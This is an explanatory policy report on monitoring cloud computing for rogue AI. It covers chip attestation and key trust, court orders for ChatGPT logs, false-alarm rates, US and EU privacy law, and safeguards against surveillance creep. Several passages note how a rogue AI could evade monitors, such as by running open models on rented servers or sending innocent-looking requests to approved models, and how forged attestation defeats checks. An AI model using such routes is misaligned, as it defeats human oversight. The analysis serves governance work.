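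Physically unclonable functions are a less developed solution for AI processors than open roots of trust. *InterPUF* (2026) proposes using them to authenticate chiplets, the separate pieces of silicon that make up many modern processors. The scheme would also check each connection between chiplets in a handful of clock cycles, so the processor could repeat the check often while it runs.

A verifier could also require signatures from several makers. If an adversary has a 10% chance of having any one maker's keys, its chance of having the keys of two is 1%, but only if the two risks are independent. TEE.fail showed how these risks can be linked, since a forged Intel report made a genuine NVIDIA report from another machine look valid. Two American makers might also receive the same secret order from their government. For a treaty, the roots of trust would have to belong to different countries,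 and each report would have to prove that all the signing chips were in the same machine.

### Could two rival states trust the same chip?

Gloria Z argues that commercial demand can supply much of what governments need. Companies that sell private AI services lose customers if their enclaves leak, so they have reason to pay for audits, reproducible builds and better hardware. The many published attacks don't prove confidential computing is unsound, because every complicated system has bugs, and years of deliberate attacks can expose the easy ones so they get fixed. AI that is good at finding flaws helps attackers but also speeds up repairs.

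This optimism is about where the technology is heading. Gloria Z considers today's enclaves too vulnerable for an international treaty and sees no settled answer to who controls the keys. A company also gains little from securing its product against a hostile state that has its own engineers and free access to the building.

By contrast, the draft design that records network traffic with taps recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms inspectors have worked on this problem for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness. A new AI chip also takes years to reach data centres.

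Network taps only partly avoid the hardware problem. Each side must still trust its own processors, and the computers that analyse the recorded traffic need a lot of complicated software. The draft also says that cameras, sensors or guards will be needed for the foreseeable future, because seals and unclonable functions are unlikely to stop a very capable state. But a cheat would have to keep defeating several separate checks at once, whereas one extracted key might be enough if attestation were the only check.

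People disagree largely because they have different verifiers in mind. A regulator that supervises companies in its own country can probably accept an American root key, particularly if that country is the United States or a close ally. Its main hardware problem is physical access, which it can address by sending inspectors, requiring guards and checking ownership certificates. Ordinary commercial progress could be enough for this kind of verifier.

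Rival states also need to know that a chip maker has never shared its keys with its own government. Foreign banks and ministries want the same assurance, so there is some commercial demand for it, but a maker cannot prove that it has kept its keys secret.

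## The conflict between watching users and finding rogue AI

Any search for rogue AI among ordinary customers will mostly examine people who have done nothing wrong, many of whom tell AI services things they would tell few other people. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of how people use ChatGPT, such as drafting an intimate letter to a partner, asking about their immigration status or developing a secret trading strategy. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a model is more useful the more it remembers, which also gives the company a fuller record of the user's life.

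Cloud tenants have secrets of their own. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that companies often train models on data containing confidential or identifiable information, particularly in health and finance. If a tenant runs an AI service for other people, a search of its server can also expose those people's conversations.

### Courts can order companies to hand over stored chats

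The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for records of ChatGPT's conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, with identifying details removed. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out conversations from OpenAI's business and education customers and from developers who build on its models.

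The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for those conversations and hand over only the results.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the full order in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein considered three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the data. Stein also found that unrelated conversations might help OpenAI's defence, and that users had given the company their data voluntarily. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US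 copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as recently discovered.

The publishers have to keep the conversations confidential, so the order did not make anybody's chats public. But it shows that a company cannot promise to keep stored conversations to itself. Removing names doesn't fully protect users either, because someone who mentions their job, their town and a rare illness may still be identifiable. If a provider keeps 30 days of prompts to catch misuse, a court could demand those too.

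Government requests have affected far fewer people. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026, an elevenfold rise in 18 months but still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received two such requests in the second half of 2025.

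Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act, a US statute, requires investigators to get a warrant for prompts and responses, and that federal investigators seem to agree. She is more worried about "reverse" warrants. An ordinary warrant names a suspect's account, but a reverse prompt warrant would require the provider to identify everyone who typed a particular thing. A provider that searches all its accounts for signs of rogue AI would already have built much of the software needed to comply.

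Something similar happened with location data after Google began to comply with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a crime scene. These warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. An enclave that deletes each prompt after answering it protects users in the same way, because the provider has nothing readable to hand over.

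### A thousand false alarms for ten rogue tenants

Suppose a regulator has a test for rogue AI and applies it to 1,000,000 cloud tenants, ten of whom are rogue. The test catches 99% of rogue tenants and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The expected results are

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only about one in a hundred flagged tenants would be rogue, even though these hypothetical error rates are much lower than those of the classifiers researchers have built that use power draw and GPU sensor readings. For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent tenants.

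Testing more often makes this worse. If the regulator ran the test daily and the errors were independent, about 31% of innocent tenants would face at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the test would probably flag the same tenants repeatedly because their lawful work looks unusual. Likely examples are security companies that attack their clients' networks with permission and laboratories that study dangerous models.

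If each tenant served 1,000 users, investigators who opened all 1,010 flagged servers would expose about a million people's conversations in order to find ten rogue tenants. The cloud operator's staff would probably look first, because they control the machines and may not need a warrant. If the servers were encrypted, the operator could not look inside them. It could instead ask each tenant to attest to its software, or close all the accounts and cut off about 1,000 innocent customers.

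A second test could reduce the number of searches. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about ten rogue tenants and one innocent one. But whatever made an innocent tenant look suspicious the first time could easily do so again, so the second test would have to use a different kind of evidence.

Police already narrow down suspects in stages. National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026) describes how detectives investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia used a geofence warrant. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 accounts near the scene. The detectives picked nine to examine more closely, then asked Google to name the holders of three, including the robber, Okello Chatrie. Most of the 19 stayed anonymous, but the detectives chose both the nine and the three without going back to a judge. A search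 for rogue AI could require a judge's approval before anyone identifies a tenant or reads its data.

### What the US Constitution might allow

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Lu applies both to laws that would require cloud operators to monitor AI computing.

| What the law requires of the operator | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
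|---|---|---|
| Report a customer's identity and computing use | Probably no protection for the customer | Probably lawful, as a factual disclosure |
| Judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously | Depends on what the operator has to inspect | Open to challenge, because the operator must state an opinion |
| Decrypt and inspect a customer's data | Probably a search | Probably compelled speech, if the operator has to write a decryption tool |

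The Fourth Amendment does not stop a company from searching its own servers for its own reasons, but courts may treat the company as the government's agent if the government requires the search. Lu draws on cases in which courts accepted that Facebook and Microsoft scanned for child sexual abuse images to protect their businesses. The law requires platforms to report the images they find, but not to look for them. Cloud operators do not publicly claim to inspect the models their tenants train, so they would struggle to show a business reason if a new law made them start.

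Police may also need a warrant to follow up an automatic alert. They can generally repeat a private search without one, but can't go beyond it. US appeals courts disagree about whether officers can open a file without a warrant if software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. The courts that allow this rely on how accurately software can match a file with a known illegal image. If an alert had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, the police would have a much weaker argument for skipping the warrant.

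Encryption helps a tenant show that it expected privacy, but courts have not settled whether that expectation is reasonable when the data are in the cloud. People who favor protecting encrypted data compare it to a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment does not stop the police from translating a text they have lawfully obtained. Lu finds the briefcase comparison stronger because a key keeps people out in a way that a language does not. A tenant who chooses confidential computing has also deliberately acted to hide its data from the operator.

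Contracts can strengthen or weaken a customer's expectation of privacy. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search by accepting the company's terms. Another held that customers could still expect privacy in their email even though the provider had reserved the right to access it. Lu finds that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave cloud customers in control of their data and contain no notice of monitoring for the police, which supports an expectation of privacy.

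But a company might draft its terms differently. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's argument that a user suing the company had agreed to let it disclose prompts to third parties when accepting its terms and privacy policy.

The First Amendment argument about decryption is weaker. Lu contends that forcing an operator to write a back door would make the operator contradict its public promises of privacy. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, but many distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's demand in 2016 that Apple help unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

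Since Lu wrote, the Supreme Court has strengthened the Fourth Amendment argument. In June 2026 it ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, even for a short period and even when a technology company holds them (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the central passages). Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them, or only because using the service exposed them.

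Prompts are certainly sensitive. It is less clear whether users mean to share them with the company, because they want its computers to process them. But the company cannot read a prompt inside an enclave, so the user has a good argument that they never meant to share it with the company.

Lu's conclusion about chip-hours probably still holds after the ruling, because operators record chip-hours for their own billing and the records reveal fairly little. But the Court protected location records even though they are not the content of a conversation, so detailed power readings that reveal what a tenant is doing might be protected too.

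The ruling still allows searches with a warrant. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was specific enough and backed by enough evidence. The ruling would probably not have helped ChatGPT's users against the New York Times, since the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and the publishers are private parties.

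### Europe's rules on personal data

European law relies less on what a person expected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public authorities. An organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. It generally needs the person's consent or a specific law to use the data for a new purpose incompatible with the original one.

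The GDPR protects information about identifiable people. It would almost always cover prompts from individuals, but would often not cover figures on how many chips a large company rents. A provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping prompts for a short time to prevent serious misuse, but it would have to weigh that interest against its users' rights.

The GDPR also limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, the person affected can usually demand a human review. That right could conflict with a private monitoring system that lets nobody read a flagged conversation. One solution would be to allow customers who appeal to unlock the relevant conversation for the reviewer.

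A government that required monitoring would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such retention only to counter a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review.

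The 2020 judgment set similar conditions for automated analysis of everyone's communications records. It added that a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone. For the million tenants, this would mean about 1,000 human reviews to keep false alarms from harming innocent customers. These cases concerned telephone and internet records, but a law requiring AI companies to keep everyone's prompts would probably face at least as strict a test, since prompts reveal more.

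Europe has a clearer precedent on decryption than the United States. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that Russia could not require the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt its users' end-to-end encrypted messages. Complying would have weakened encryption for every user, including those not suspected of anything. A law that required a back door in every enclave would be open to the same objection.

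### Three policies for private inference

The best argument for requiring readable logs for the most capable models is that nobody can list every kind of misuse in advance. An investigator with a readable history can notice something new, connect it with earlier sessions and find out what happened. Readable logs also help to clear innocent people. A security company that triggers an alert can point to the conversation and the contract behind it, but it has little to respond to if the log shows only a category and a severity score. If the rule covers only a few models, people with sensitive work can use others.

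The rule mostly harms honest users, whose logs become available to courts and hackers. A rogue AI could avoid it by running an open model on a rented server.

**Permit sealed inference only with attested safeguards.** Supporters want every private AI service to prove that its safety checks are running, so that no employee has to read the prompts. The policy could cover open models on rented servers, which the first policy would miss. It also lets the operator respond to an alarm by asking for an attestation before it considers closing the account.

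This policy needs trustworthy hardware and a body that approves software, and either could fail. It also would not stop an AI from sending innocent-looking requests to an approved model.

One option is to leave private inference unrestricted, on the grounds that restrictions might achieve little. A rogue AI can use an ordinary account in good standing, a hacked server or somebody's gaming computer, so limits on enclaves would mainly burden people who obey the law, including journalists who protect sources, doctors, and developers who use enclaves to prevent the theft of their models. Operators could still check identities, measure computing use and close accounts after a credible report. The argument is strongest for small models and weakest for a server that could run a stolen frontier model, where the operator could not confirm a well-founded suspicion.

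A government could combine these policies, for example by requiring readable logs when a developer serves its most capable model, attested safeguards on large rented servers, and nothing on laptops. It would then be difficult to keep each rule from expanding beyond the systems it was written for.

### Could private monitoring lead to ordinary surveillance?

Some opponents reject attested monitoring however well it protects privacy today. They argue that the hard part of surveillance is getting a check onto every machine. Once the law requires every AI server to run an approved filter, a government that wants to find critics as well as weapon makers only has to change what the filter detects. Opponents add that the people who design the system may care about privacy but will not control it later. They see the same pattern in laws that require age checks to protect children.

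The growth of geofence warrants supports this argument. Google built its location database for its own services, and police requests for the data grew quickly after the company showed that it could fulfill them.

A second part of the objection is about control over what people may run. Companies have long used protected hardware to stop customers from copying films or installing unapproved software on their own devices. An approved list of AI models would give whoever maintains it similar power over a much more important technology. Since changing one weight changes the hash, a researcher who adjusted an open model would need permission to run the result. Large companies could handle the delay and paperwork more easily than a student could. Chips that run only approved software would extend this power to every machine that contains them.

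Supporters reply that published code and attestation can bind governments and companies as well as users. A company with an ordinary logging system can start searching for something new without telling anyone, but a change to a published and attested filter would show up in its measurement, and users' devices could refuse the new version. Auditors could apply the same method to a government's own AI systems, for example to check that an agency is not using them to monitor citizens. Supporters add that if private monitoring fails politically, governments may demand readable logs instead.

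The reply works well against secret changes, but much less well against open ones. If a law requires everyone to accept the new filter, users can see exactly how the surveillance has grown but have no alternative. It is also weaker if the company publishes only the filter's hash, because users then cannot check what the filter searches for. And a government that obtained a chip maker's signing key could fake the attestation.

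### Limits that could hold

Designers and lawmakers could limit the growth of monitoring in several ways. Each depends partly on law.

| Limit | What technology can enforce | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow published criteria | The server runs only the checks in its measured software | Which behaviour the checks may cover |
| Public counts of alerts | The enclave signs a running total that nobody can secretly reduce | A duty to publish the total and find out how many alerts were wrong |
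| Outside approval of new rules | The key server releases keys only to versions that several bodies have signed | Who those bodies are, and protection from secret orders to sign |
| A compute threshold | The operator applies the checks only to tenants with enough GPUs | Where the threshold lies and who may lower it |

Some criteria are hard to publish in a form people can understand. A rule that blocks one exact file is easy to read, but a filter for cyberattacks is usually an AI model, and people can't readily tell from its weights what it will flag. The published description could list only "cyberattacks" while the filter also flagged harmless security research. Auditors would have to test the filter on many examples and publish its error rates, including those for lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones.

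Counts would help outsiders notice when monitoring grows. In the example with a million tenants, outsiders should expect about 1,010 alerts. If the number rose to 5,000 the next month without an increase in customers, somebody would have to explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish counts of government requests, but a count meant to measure monitoring has to include the alerts that a company's own systems produce. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, more than 860 times the number of government requests for content.

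Outside approval must allow for frequent updates. One arrangement would let the provider improve a filter with one auditor's signature but require four out of five signatures to add a new category of behaviour. The key server can check the number of signatures, but people would still have to judge whether a supposed improvement adds a category. Choosing signatories from several countries would make it harder for any one government to pressure enough of them.

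A compute threshold protects small users and reduces false alarms. Suppose only 20,000 of the million tenants rent enough hardware to run a highly capable model, and eight of the ten rogue tenants are among them. The same test would then produce about eight true alarms and 20 false ones, but it would miss the two rogue tenants below the threshold.

The threshold would be hard to maintain, though. Very large models already fit on one server, and better software lets smaller machines run more capable models each year. Regulators would have a legitimate reason to lower the threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary users. A law could require a public vote for every reduction, along with new evidence that models below the old threshold are dangerous.

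Technology cannot control how an alert is used once it has left the enclave. An official who learns that a tenant has triggered an alert can tell the tax authorities or the immigration service, and the hashes that verify the enclave's code will not reveal this disclosure. Only law can restrict the alert to its original purpose, keep it out of unrelated prosecutions and punish officials who misuse it. Lawmakers could also set a date on which the scheme ends unless they vote to renew it.
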